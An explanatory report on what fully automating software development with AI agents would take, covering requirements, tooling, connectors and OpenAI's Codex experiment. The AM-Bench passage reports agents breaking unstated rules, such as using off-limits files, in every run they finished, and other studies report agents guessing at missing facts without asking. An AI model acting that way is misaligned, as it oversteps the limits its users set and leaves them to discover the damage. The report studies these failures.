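# Automating the whole of software development with AI agents: what it would take and what stands in the way

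## What full automation of software development means

Software development is the work of turning an idea for a program into one that people use, and keeping it useful for as long as they use it. Writing code is one part of that work. Since about 2023, companies have handed more and more of it to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. Agents now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Whether they could also do everything else, with no people in between, depends a good deal on what "everything else" includes and how strictly "no people" is defined.

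### The stages, and a gym

Take a local gym that wants its members to subscribe, pay every month and book classes from their phones. The gym has an owner, a few hundred members in a spreadsheet and no technical staff. Between the owner's wish and a working service lie seven stages, which together make up the development stack:

- Specify: settle what the software must do, precisely enough to check the result against it. Does a member who freezes her subscription on the 14th pay for half the month?
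- Design: choose the main parts and how they fit together, such as where the member records live and which company processes the payments.
- Build: write the code.
- Check: find out whether the code meets the specification, including in cases that nobody thought to try, like two members taking the last place in a class in the same second.
- Release: put the software into production, the live system that real users depend on, as opposed to a test copy. For the gym this means moving everyone over from the spreadsheet without charging anyone twice.
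- Run: keep the service going. The payment company has an outage at six in the morning on the first of the month, and someone has to notice and decide whether to retry the charges.
- Maintain: change the software for years, as the owner adds family memberships, the tax rules move and a borrowed component turns out to have a security hole.

Real projects constantly return to earlier items in this list. The failed charges on the first of the month, for instance, require a change to the specification, because nobody had decided how long a member may keep booking without paying.

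Public discussion tends to cover only the building stage. In MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama complained that popular accounts reduce the job to its "undergrad programming part", in which a programmer is given a specification for a little function and implements it. The job also includes moving millions of lines from an old language to a newer one, documenting ten-year-old code and reviewing other people's changes. Solar-Lezama's co-author Alex Gu called code completion "the easy part" compared with everything else.

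### How an agent works on code

Suppose the gym's owner asks for a button that freezes a membership. A language model on its own can only produce text, so it works inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, runs its actions and selects the information it receives. The harness passes the model the request and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, such as a search of the code for the word "membership". The harness runs the search and adds the result to the context, which is the text and other information the model can use at one moment. The model then requests a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads an error message and edits again. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops it. Context has a size limit, called the context window, and a large codebase does not fit inside it, so much of the harness's job is choosing what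 to include.

The final output is usually a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared codebase. A person or a program checks the change before merging it.

Coding tools reached this point quickly. Early assistants such as GitHub Copilot completed code that a programmer had begun (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, *Assistance to Autonomy*, 2026). People later copied snippets from chatbots into their editors. Agents that edit files and run code themselves spread during 2025. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, places the turning point in November 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5.

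### Four degrees of automation

"AI has automated software development" can mean at least four things, and a different observation would establish each.

The first degree is that agents write all the code. A product meets this test if its entire version history over several months contains no line typed by a person, even in urgent night-time fixes. Some teams already meet it. Katelyn Lesse, who heads platform engineering at Anthropic, told a conference in October 2026 that the company's model, Claude, writes literally all of the code for the systems her team builds and maintains, according to Yang Liang's *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code across the company at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

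The first degree is also the easiest to overrate. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The gap between code output and productivity looks even wider outside the laboratories. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) summarises a study of more than 700 software firms in which agents significantly increased the amount of code developers produced but did not increase the amount of software the firms shipped.

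At the second degree, no person reads the code. The test is that pull requests merge without anyone opening them, and that faults reach users no more often, and do no more damage, than they did when people read every change. The second condition is needed because a team that had given up on reading its code would also meet the first. Giving up is tempting because there is so much to read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

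Anthropic has part of what this requires. An automated reviewer reads each proposed change, and in a retrospective analysis Anthropic found that it would have stopped about one in three of the bugs behind earlier incidents at claude.ai, the company's chat service. Very good engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool is plainly useful as an additional reviewer, but the analysis does not show how much it would miss as the only one. Lesse's team still involves people in checking. When it moved a large codebase from Python to Rust, the kind of migration on Solar-Lezama's list, engineers designed the checks that would confirm the result, while agents did the coding and much of the detailed verification. Agents there are allowed to repair tests without human involvement. The company is still working out how to let them change the codebase itself on their own, and Lesse says its engineering managers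 are very cautious about it.

The third degree removes every human action between the stated wish and the running software. The evidence would be a complete log, from the owner's message to the first member tapping the new button, that shows no approvals and no interventions, meaning points where a person corrects, redirects or helps an agent. The log would have to stay clean over many changes in a row and through the six o'clock outage. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) retells a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This case falls short of the third degree only because the decision to deploy was left to a person. Data on how often engineers refuse such requests would help show whether their approval is a safeguard or a formality.

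At the fourth degree, nobody with software expertise is needed at all. Evidence of this would be organisations like the gym that run custom software for years, through failures and changes of mind, with nobody on staff or on call who can read the code, and that do as well as organisations with engineers.

Each of the four degrees mostly builds on the one before, but either of the last two can be met without the other. An experienced engineer might meet the third degree but not the fourth by writing a request so exact that agents need nothing further, where the gym's owner would have forgotten to mention refunds. An agent that interrupts the owner five times to ask about refunds fails the third but may still meet the fourth, since answering takes knowledge of gyms and none of software. Measuring automation therefore requires asking what the people who intervened needed to know, as well as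 counting their interventions.

### The strictest meaning, and the compiler

*How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) defines full automation as "completely eliminating the need for people with software engineering expertise" at technology companies, which is the fourth degree. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu work at Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training agents. They call full automation far more ambitious than building an AI that can write code, mainly on historical grounds.

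Compilers, the programs that translate the code people write into the machine code a processor executes, produce nearly all machine code today. Programming has continued as a profession even though, by a naive measure, it was almost completely automated decades ago. Erdil and colleagues give a newer example. In 2000, a web developer had to write a large amount of custom code to make a page that keeps loading items as the reader scrolls. By 2025, a developer could do the same in a few lines with a ready-made library, yet the number of software engineers had grown. Erdil and colleagues expected AI to continue this pattern for a while. They thought agents would soon write the vast majority of lines, and engineers would spend their time defining scope, planning features, testing and coordinating between teams.

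The argument that the first degree does not bring the fourth with it seems right, but it is a weaker guide to what happens afterwards, because compilers and agents take over different work. A compiler starts from a complete statement of behaviour in a formal language. If the gym's code refunds half a month, a programmer decided that it should. An agent starts from a vaguer description and fills in the gaps. Anthropic's staff can already give Claude an underspecified problem, supplying the goal and leaving the method to the model. So agents are starting to make some of the decisions that programmers kept when compilers took over the translation.

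Unlike agents, though, compilers reached the second degree long ago, and hardly anyone reads the machine code they produce. Programmers can skip it because a compiler applies fixed rules and long use has exposed most of its faults. They have no such assurance with language models. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that variation between runs and invented content were universally acknowledged problems in the studies they reviewed.

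Erdil and colleagues draw a further conclusion that is easier to dispute. They hold that full automation would take an AI able to do nearly everything a person can do at a computer, a "drop-in remote worker", and hence that software engineering may be among the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate and among the last that it finishes. But their definition does not obviously require so much. A company could dispense with all its engineers and still employ salespeople, lawyers and a founder with opinions. Their implicit reply is that engineers would move into product management and executive roles that draw on the same expertise, so that the need for it survives until those roles go as well. How late the fourth degree comes thus turns partly on whether a product manager at a software company really needs to understand software, or only needs agents good enough to make up for not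 understanding it. (What is missing in the meantime, they think, is mostly richer training environments, which are also what Mechanize makes.)

Events in the year and a half since they wrote fit the first half of their forecast. Agents took over writing the code at the laboratories, and the engineers stayed but now do a different job. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, relative to technical expertise and implementation. But junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of the technical staff between early 2025 and 2026, according to figures Yang takes from the same study.

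### Where things stand in December 2026

The laboratories have reached the first degree in places and none of the others in general. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation. Yet very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention, and people still set the priorities and decided what to deploy. The November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Some of that rise may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed, as The Rundown AI notes. Estimated success rates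 also varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to the index in the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. All of these figures describe experts delegating to agents inside AI companies. The gym's software is far simpler than theirs, but the gym's owner could not judge whether a pull request was good.

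### Seven conditions

Agents would need seven things to turn the gym's wish into a service that still works five years later.

1. Someone or something must produce a clear statement of what the owner wants, including the parts the owner has not thought about.
2. Agents need access to the tools and knowledge that a developer on the project would have, much of which nobody has written down.
3. Their work has to stay coherent over long periods, so that the hundredth change still fits the design that the first one assumed.
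4. Something other than a human reader must be able to establish that the code is right.
5. Agents need authority to act in production, where a mistake charges real cards.
6. They must be reliable enough that nobody has to stand by.
7. There must be a way for agents to learn whatever they still lack, including skills that no automatic test can score.

Strength in one stage does not make up for weakness in another. If an agent completed each of the seven stages unaided 95% of the time, and failures were independent, it would take only about 70% of wishes through all seven without help (0.95^7 ≈ 0.70).

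Of the seven, checking has the clearest evidence of shaping where companies use agents. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues sorted 92 peer-reviewed studies of software agents by stage and found that companies use them mostly where a machine can test the result. Five of the 18 studies on testing took place in companies, but none of the seven on working out requirements did. The sample lags behind practice because it leaves out companies' own reports. It has no industrial study devoted to writing code, though agents now write most of the code at Anthropic. It may also favour stages for which researchers already had benchmarks. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if agents improve their work by running it and seeing what breaks. A test can catch a program that charges a member twice, but if the specification leaves out refunds, nothing fails until a member asks for her money back. For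 this reason, Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues think that bringing agents into the early stages depends first on inventing suitable feedback, and only then on better models.

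## Deciding what to build and writing it down

Before an agent can build anything for the gym, someone has to settle what the owner wants. Suppose the owner types "let members pause their subscription". Everyone who works at the gym would understand that. But a program has to do something definite in every case that can arise, and this sentence establishes only that pausing should be possible. It leaves at least nine other decisions open:

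| Decision | Where the answer can come from |
|---|---|
| On which date does each member pay? | Documents: the payment company's records |
| Can the payment company suspend a subscription, or does the software have to cancel it and start a new one? | Documents: the payment company's manual |
| How long must the gym keep payment records? | Documents: the tax rules |
| Does a paused member keep her profile and booking history? | Safe assumption: yes |
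| Does she get an email confirming the pause? | Safe assumption: yes |
| If she pauses mid-month, does she get money back? | Only the owner |
| How long may a pause last, and how many may she take in a year? | Only the owner |
| May the front desk override those limits for an injured member? | Only the owner |
| If prices rise during the pause, does she come back at the old one? | Only the owner |

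An agent can safely make an assumption if most owners would choose the same thing and a wrong guess is easy to undo. It can assume that a gym wants to keep members' booking history, but not what the refund rule is, because gyms differ and money will already have changed hands by the time anyone notices a mistake. The agent has to judge which assumptions are safe before it knows the answers, and it can be misled by outdated documents, such as a leaflet offering members two free months of pause a year when the owner stopped honouring the offer long ago.

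Many programmers regard deciding what to build, and specifying it, as the real work of software development. Jason Gorman wrote that the hard part, from punched cards to prompts, has always been "knowing exactly what to ask for" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, De La Cruz (2026) connects this idea to a 1987 essay by the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who argued that no single technology would remove the essential difficulty of software. On this view, AI removes incidental work, such as writing routine code, but not the work of understanding what people want. De La Cruz drew on public statements and published literature, so the paper is better evidence of what people in the field think than of any measured effect.

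*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap using 341 existing test projects (games, small apps and websites). A language model reconstructed a full requirements document for each project from its description, tests and grading rules, then cut the document down to a request that a user might type. The requests average 13 tokens (words or parts of words), while the full documents average 193 separate requirements.

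If Brooker (2026) is right, the gym's booking page could need people for longer than software most engineers would call much harder to program. He argues that system software often has a fairly simple, exact specification, so an agent with the right tools can test its attempts against that specification and improve without people. But a website has to be easy for humans to use, and only humans can judge that, which they do slowly and inconsistently.

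### What asking is worth

Chen and colleagues then let six models question a simulated user for up to 20 rounds. Each model received only the short wish, while another language model played the user and had the full document. Each tested model then wrote its own requirements document, which scored 1 for every requirement it covered, 0 for every one it left out and −1 for every one it contradicted. The average score was 0.212 when the models could not ask questions and 0.494 when they could.

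The software improved as well. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, built the projects from three different starting points, and each kind of project had its own grading scale:

| Starting point | Websites | Small apps | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| The short wish alone | 0.271 | 0.451 | 0.012 |
| A document the model wrote without asking | 0.384 | 0.543 | 0.273 |
| A document the model wrote after asking | 0.659 | 0.943 | 0.418 |

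The model had no more information in the middle row than in the top one, so writing the requirements down before coding evidently helps by itself. For games, it helped more than the questions did.

The questions would probably help a real gym owner less, because the simulated user could look up every answer in a list drawn partly from the rules used to grade the software. A real owner has no such list and may never have thought about price rises during a pause. Chen and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the simulated user one of three manners, modelled on real conversations between developers and agents. When the user was a precise expert, 45% of the questions revealed at least one requirement, compared with 18% for a vague user and 21% for one who kept changing their mind.

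The highest-scoring model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, asked the least productive questions, with only a fifth of them bringing out any information. It wrote the best documents even when it could not ask questions, so part of its lead must come from guessing well. The same model also played the user, which may have helped. Claude and GPT asked more productive questions inside the coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex than on their own, but wrote worse documents. Chen and colleagues suggest having a model without a harness write the requirements, then giving them to a coding agent.

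### How often agents ask

That experiment set the models up to ask questions, but on a real job an agent first has to notice that something is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this at the data company Scale AI in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They started with 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve, half of them software changes and half database queries. In each task, they removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary facts, such as the value a program should use when it can't read its input. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only when a question asked about one of those facts.

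Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69% of the software tasks when given all the facts, but only 9% when it had to ask for the missing ones, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85% to 5%, and GPT-5.4 from 67% to 1%. The drop is steep partly because the test was designed so that an agent could pass only by recovering every missing fact. Still, the four models tested asked about only 24% to 36% of the missing facts. These models date from early 2026, and current ones may do better.

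It also matters when an agent asks its questions. Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in a database task when it could read the task but not open the database, and 61% when it could do both. An agent that interviews the gym's owner for an hour and then works without asking anything more would therefore miss most of what it needs to ask.

Agents also seem to notice some kinds of gap in their instructions much more readily than others. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 general computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or producing a report from a log. With full instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. When the instructions left out the goal, success fell to 12.5%, mostly because the agents did not finish. When the instructions left out the constraints, such as which files were off limits, the agents finished as often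 as with full instructions but broke an unstated rule in every run they finished.

The agents rarely asked about what their instructions left out. Across all the incomplete versions, they asked for information or permission in 9% to 11% of runs in three of the harnesses, and in 27% in the fourth. Nobody answered them, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by giving each run that asked the same system's average result with full instructions. By this estimate, answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Presumably an agent gets stuck without a goal but can keep working without a constraint. For example, an agent building the pause button might well ask what a pause should do, but never ask whether front-desk staff may see a member's medical reason for pausing.

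Models vary widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that on incomplete workplace tasks GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Evidence from real use is more encouraging. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. Some agents are therefore willing to ask, but these findings don't show whether they ask about the right things.

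Asking more questions would not solve the problem. In the experiments in *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, and the user had more work to do. A good question must matter to the task and be one this particular user can answer. The gym's owner knows whether injured members deserve longer pauses, but not what the software should do when the payment company reports the same charge twice.

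Training seems to help agents ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward for each question that hit a missing fact and a smaller penalty for each that did not. On tasks it had not seen, the model found more of the missing facts, wasted fewer questions and completed more of the work. A model trained only on database queries also improved at software changes, and vice versa. This suggests that agents guess largely because their training has never discouraged it. Trinh and colleagues point out that most coding benchmarks supply complete instructions and reward a lucky guess as much as a well-placed question.

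### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Asking also works only if someone can put the answer into words. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, by a programmer with nearly fifteen years' experience, argues that engineers can't do this for much of what they know. They know, for example, that three people have tried to change a certain module and it went badly each time, that another team will object to a certain approach, or roughly what the company will want next year. Some of this knowledge comes from unrecorded meetings, and some is "unknown knowns", which an engineer never consciously thinks about until a task calls for them. An engineer who tried to write it all down would produce millions of words and still leave things out. Requirements on speed, accessibility and security are especially easy to omit, because colleagues absorb them over time and they usually involve trade-offs.

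An agent without this knowledge has to make assumptions. The author thinks this trade-off has no perfect solution, because an agent that checked every assumption would never get anything done, and agents are so useful because they jump to conclusions that are usually right. The author also doubts that agents can, even in principle, reliably tell their good assumptions from their bad ones. Trinh and colleagues' training result counts somewhat against that doubt, since their model learned to spot missing facts, but researchers had removed those facts on purpose.

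One reader of the essay objected by imagining a team of a dozen engineers that loses all but one. Like AI agents, the replacements would have missed the old meetings, and they would make wrong assumptions and pester the one person who knows, but the reader argued that nobody would call rebuilding the team impossible. The author replied that such a company would be in serious trouble, perhaps for two years, and that automation is likewise very hard but not impossible. The same reader claimed that with a million words of notes, he could still make progress in his engineering job even if he lost his long-term memory every night. Agents can keep and prune such notes, though participants in the thread disagreed about how well.

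Better technology might narrow the gap. The author guessed that a context window of 10 to 100 million tokens could hold the most important 95% to 99% of what an engineer knows. Most leading models today have a window of about one million, and the author did not expect one of the larger size for two or three years. Another reader proposed training a separate model on each large codebase and its history and documents. A third approach is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job as a person does. ezyang (2026) notes that even such a model would often gather its knowledge at human speed, because it would have to talk to people, and that it could gain experience of putting a feature into production only by doing so.

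The comparison with new employees holds up well, and it also shows that agents lack lasting memory. A new engineer catches up because she asks about refunds once and remembers the answer for years. An agent that asks the gym's owner in March and has to ask again in June has made no progress. How much an agent can retain between sessions may therefore matter more than how much it can read at once. The gym has one owner and no old code, so a few pages of recorded answers, stored with the code, might be nearly enough. A bank with thirty years of software is in a much worse position, and one reader observed that the essay describes organisations of that kind.

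### A chain of documents

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* (August 2026) recommends keeping such answers by ending each stage of the software development lifecycle (SDLC) with a document that both people and agents can read, and starting the next stage from it.

1. **Intent.** Whoever has the idea talks it through with Claude, which asks about scope, users, constraints and what success would look like, and then writes a short file called intent.md. In Anthropic's example, customers of an insurer keep phoning to find out where their claims are. The file proposes showing claim status online and ends with an open question about whether outside loss adjusters need access too. The product owner, who is responsible for what the product does, accepts or rejects it.
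2. **Specification.** Claude turns the intent into requirements and a design, applies the company's written policies on matters like security and branding, and flags whatever it cannot reconcile. The product owner settles the flagged points with the people in charge of those policies and decides whether to build.
3. **Plan.** Claude studies the codebase and lists the files it would change, the order of work, the risks and the tests that would prove the result. It cannot edit anything until an engineer accepts the plan. Riskier plans go to a technical lead or an architect.
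4. **Code and tests.** Claude writes and runs both and opens a pull request. Reviewing agents compare the change with the specification and the plan, and the engineer answerable for that part of the code approves it.
5. **Release evidence.** Test output, review findings and approvals accumulate in the pull request. The agent may prepare the release, but a release manager has to authorise it.
6. **Incident record and new intent.** A simple script watches the live system and calls Claude when a measurement, such as the error rate, leaves its normal range. Claude diagnoses the problem and writes it up as a new intent.md. The engineer in charge of the service decides whether to fix it now, schedule it or dismiss it.

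People approve something at every step, so a company that follows the playbook is far from the third degree of automation. But for work that starts with an alert or a ticket, Anthropic describes using automatic checks or a second agent to decide whether one stage's output is good enough for the next, and calling in a person when it is not. People still sort the findings and review the resulting change.

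The gym's owner could handle the first two approvals, which Anthropic says take no engineering skill. The owner would get stuck on the third, because judging a plan requires knowing what a change to the payment code might break. Most of the decisions in the chain also come before the coding starts, although Trinh and colleagues found that many gaps appear only once work is under way. Anthropic tells engineers to update the plan whenever the code departs from it, but it treats late changes to the specification as a sign of rework. A team that tried to keep the number of late changes low could end up encouraging agents to guess. The playbook is advice from the company that sells the agent, and it suggests ways to measure each step but reports no measurements.

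### Research on requirements and design

Academic research has paid these early stages much less attention than coding. The review by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues included three studies of design and seven of requirements, against 12 of writing code and 20 of maintenance. The one design study that took place in a company concerned the formal verification of a system's architecture. A machine can check the result of that work, which fits the reviewers' view that agents spread where checking is easy. Seru and Noteboom (2026), in *Agentic Software Engineering*, reviewed work published from 2015 to 2026 and likewise found growing automation of coding, testing and deployment, with requirements and design still underexplored. The shortage of studies fits OpenAI's finding that high-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote, though it does not show that agents are bad at this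 work.

*A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measures how much three coding agents established as they worked, using a verified list of what they should have established before coding. All three did best on the intent and scope of a change and worse on the structure of the code, its interfaces and the meaning of the data. In its plans, Claude Code covered 80% of the points about where to make the change, 65% of those about how to make it, and 42% of those about its constraints and how to validate it. Codex and OpenCode showed the same pattern with lower coverage. At the gym, an agent like this would easily find the payment code but might never settle whether a paused member still counts as a member in the monthly accounts.

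The new benchmarks provide one kind of feedback for these early stages by simulating a user with a hidden list of requirements. Agents can learn from it how to draw out what somebody already knows, but not how to handle questions that nobody has decided yet. To decide those, the owner may need something to react to. Agents make this easier because they write code quickly, so one can build the pause button two ways in an afternoon and let the owner try both. Anthropic already recommends that product owners revise a mock-up of each screen before the build begins. But the owner will not learn from a mock-up that a third of the members pause every August, and will find that out from the September accounts.

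## Giving agents the tools and knowledge a developer has

Suppose the gym's owner has settled the rules for pausing a membership, and an agent is about to write the code. Besides reading the existing code, a human developer would start the app and click through it, read last night's errors, search the staff chat for what someone promised a member in the spring, and open the designer's drawing of the new screen. An agent can do these things only if its harness gives it a way to.

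| What a developer uses | How an agent can reach it |
|---|---|
| Code | Command line: search, read and edit files |
| Running application | Command line to start a copy, then requests to its programming interface |
| Browser | Chrome's developer tools, or screen control |
| Logs | A query language, or a connector such as Honeycomb's |
| Issue tracker | Command line (GitHub has its own tool), or a connector such as Linear's |
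| Chat history | A connector such as Slack's |
| Cloud console | The provider's command line or programming interface, or a connector such as Supabase's |
| Design files | A connector such as Figma's |

On the command line, an agent types the same text commands as a developer and reads the output. A programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs, and an agent can write a short script to send them. A connector is a small program that presents a service's functions to a model in a standard form. When none of these is available, the model can control the screen by receiving pictures of it and responding with clicks and keystrokes.

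### How a connector works

Connectors usually follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A shared standard means each harness and each service needs only one piece of connecting software, so ten harnesses and fifty services need 60 pieces instead of the 500 links they could need if every pair had its own.

Monthly downloads of MCP's development kits had quadrupled during 2026 to more than 400 million by July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Agents now make nearly 20% of monthly interactive queries on the log service Honeycomb, the company said in Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026). The Honeycomb figure is probably a better sign of real use, because automated systems account for many software downloads.

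Say the gym's staff use Slack, and the agent wants to know what they have told members about refunds.

1. The harness asks the Slack connector for a list of its tools. Each entry gives a name, a description in plain language and the inputs that the tool accepts.
2. The harness adds the list to the context. The model picks the search tool and fills in the inputs, such as the word "refund" and a range of dates.
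3. The harness sends the call, along with a credential showing on whose behalf the agent is acting.
4. The connector checks the inputs, runs the search and returns the messages it found.
5. The harness adds the messages to the context, and the model carries on.

Some calls take more than one exchange. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a connector that needs confirmation or a missing detail returns a question, and the harness repeats the call with the answer attached. The protocol keeps no session between calls, so to continue a longer job, such as filling a shopping basket, the model has to pass back an identifier it received at the start.

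### How connectors fail

When nobody is watching an agent, its worst failures are the ones it cannot detect. Many errors are detectable. If the agent enters a date in the wrong format, for example, the connector returns a message explaining the problem, and the model can correct the date and try again. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a different kind of error, which the harness may not pass on to the model. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the model never sees this error with the protocol's TypeScript toolkit.

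Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, went through 833 confirmed faults that developers had reported in real connectors. Several of their cases would be hard for an agent to notice:

- **Missing functions.** The connector for Stripe, a payment company, did not offer the tools for handling disputed charges.
- **Stale data.** A user had overridden some settings in a service, but the results did not show the change.
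- **Rate limits.** A connector from Amazon Web Services did not limit requests and had no way of noticing when there were too many.
- **False results.** A connector to a store of notes returned nothing for certain addresses containing an underscore, although the notes existed. Others reported success after a tool had failed.

An agent that looks for past refund disputes and gets an empty list may well conclude that the gym has never had any. Owotogbe and colleagues chose projects with many reported faults, so their collection shows what can go wrong but not how often. The 55 connector developers they surveyed had met an average of 20 of the 27 fault types. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) reports another survey, in which 67% of practitioners had met problems handling a tool's response and 38% had met problems with authentication (proving who is making the call).

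Missing credentials can be hard for an agent to detect, because the specification lets a connector list only the tools that the caller has permission to use. An agent without the right permission would see a shorter list and no error, so it could not tell whether a missing tool was forbidden or had never been built.

Caching can also make data stale. Since July 2026, a connector has attached a lifetime to its list of tools and to any documents it offers for reading, so that a harness can reuse a copy instead of requesting them again. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* presents this as a gain, because the lifetime specifies exactly how long the harness's copy of the tool list stays fresh. But if the gym's timetable had a lifetime of five minutes, an agent could still plan for a class that the owner cancelled three minutes ago.

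### Choosing a route

Developers disagree about whether connectors are worth having when a command-line tool does the same job. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared the two on one software task, using seven harnesses and five models. In the main set of runs, agents failed 3 times out of 19 with each. Failures cost more with connectors, where they accounted for 12.9% of spending, compared with 2.2% on the command line.

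The choice of harness made a much bigger difference. Two harnesses that cannot use MCP finished every run in the main set and cost between 5 and 28 times less than five widely used ones, even when none of them had a connector attached. The result comes from one task, so it is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that anyone comparing connectors should use the same harness throughout.

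Agents also do not always use the tools they have. In the same study, only 6 of 21 runs relied exclusively on the connector the researchers supplied. *CodeCompass* (2026) gave agents a tool that maps how the parts of a codebase depend on one another, and told them to call it before editing any file. The agents ignored the tool in 58% of trials.

The trials that used the map scored 99.5% on average, and those that did not scored 80.2%. That gap overstates the map's benefit, because 31 of the 37 trials that used it came from one group of tasks, those with hidden dependencies. Adding a checklist to the end of the instructions raised the map's use to 100% of trials in that group.

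Screen control has improved quickly. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests it on long professional tasks that span several desktop programs. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 108 tasks and that the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark can award partial credit, so Astra may not have completed 72.6% of the tasks. Still, an agent that can work a screen for 40 minutes could probably use a cloud console that has no connector.

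### OpenAI's million-line experiment

In late August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI started a new product in an empty repository (the shared store for a project's files and their history) and banned themselves from writing any code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first five months. Lopopolo uses "harness" broadly, to include the documents and automatic checks in the repository as well as the software around the model.

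Codex, running on GPT-5 at first, generated even the initial folder structure from a few existing templates. By February 2026 the repository held about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. The engineers had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, and that rate rose as the team grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, some daily, and a few outsiders were testing it. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, though it had no comparison group.

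The code works out to about 670 lines per pull request. To read everything, an engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 new lines a day.

Progress was slower than expected at first. Lopopolo attributes this to the agent's environment, which lacked the tools and structure Codex needed to work towards large goals. The engineers broke each goal into smaller pieces and had Codex build those first. When it failed, they asked what it was missing and had it build that too, rather than telling it to try harder.

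Once Codex was writing code quickly, progress was limited by the time people had to test it. An engineer had to open the app, click around and report what was wrong. The team removed much of that work by giving Codex a way to inspect the app directly.

Codex works on each change in a separate folder with its own copy of the code. The team made it possible to run the app from any of these folders, so an agent could try out its change while others worked on theirs.

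Codex could use Chrome's developer tools to read a page's structure, take screenshots and click through a task. It compared the page before and after, fixed what was wrong, restarted the app and repeated the test until it ran cleanly.

**Queryable logs.** Each copy of the app had its own logs and performance measurements, which the system deleted when the task ended. Codex could search them with standard query languages. An engineer could therefore ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex could check whether it did.

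With these in place, single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often overnight.

### A map of the project

The team also had to decide how to tell Codex about the project. It first tried one big instruction file, AGENTS.md, which went badly. The file took up context that the agent needed for the task and the code. So many rules were marked as important that the agent could not tell which ones mattered. The rules also went out of date, and nobody could easily check which were still true.

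The engineers cut the file to about 100 lines and turned it into a table of contents. The documentation moved into folders that hold design decisions, product specifications, plans for current and finished work, known shortcomings, and a quality grade for each part of the product. An agent starts from the short file and opens only the documents its task needs. Automatic checks confirm that the documents are current and properly linked, and an agent runs regularly to find descriptions that no longer match the code and propose corrections.

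Everything Codex needed had to be in the repository, because it had no access to anything else. If the engineers agreed on a design in Slack, someone had to record the decision in a repository file. Otherwise, as Lopopolo points out, it would be as inaccessible to the agent as to a new employee who joined three months later.

This partly answers *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, which doubts that engineers can write down most of what they know. But OpenAI's team had an unusually easy version of the problem. Its project was five months old, so the engineers could record decisions as they made them, and there was no undocumented history from before the agents arrived. The need for visibility also led the team to prefer well-known, stable components. The team sometimes had Codex write a small function afresh because that took less effort than working around an outside library whose workings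 Codex could not easily inspect.

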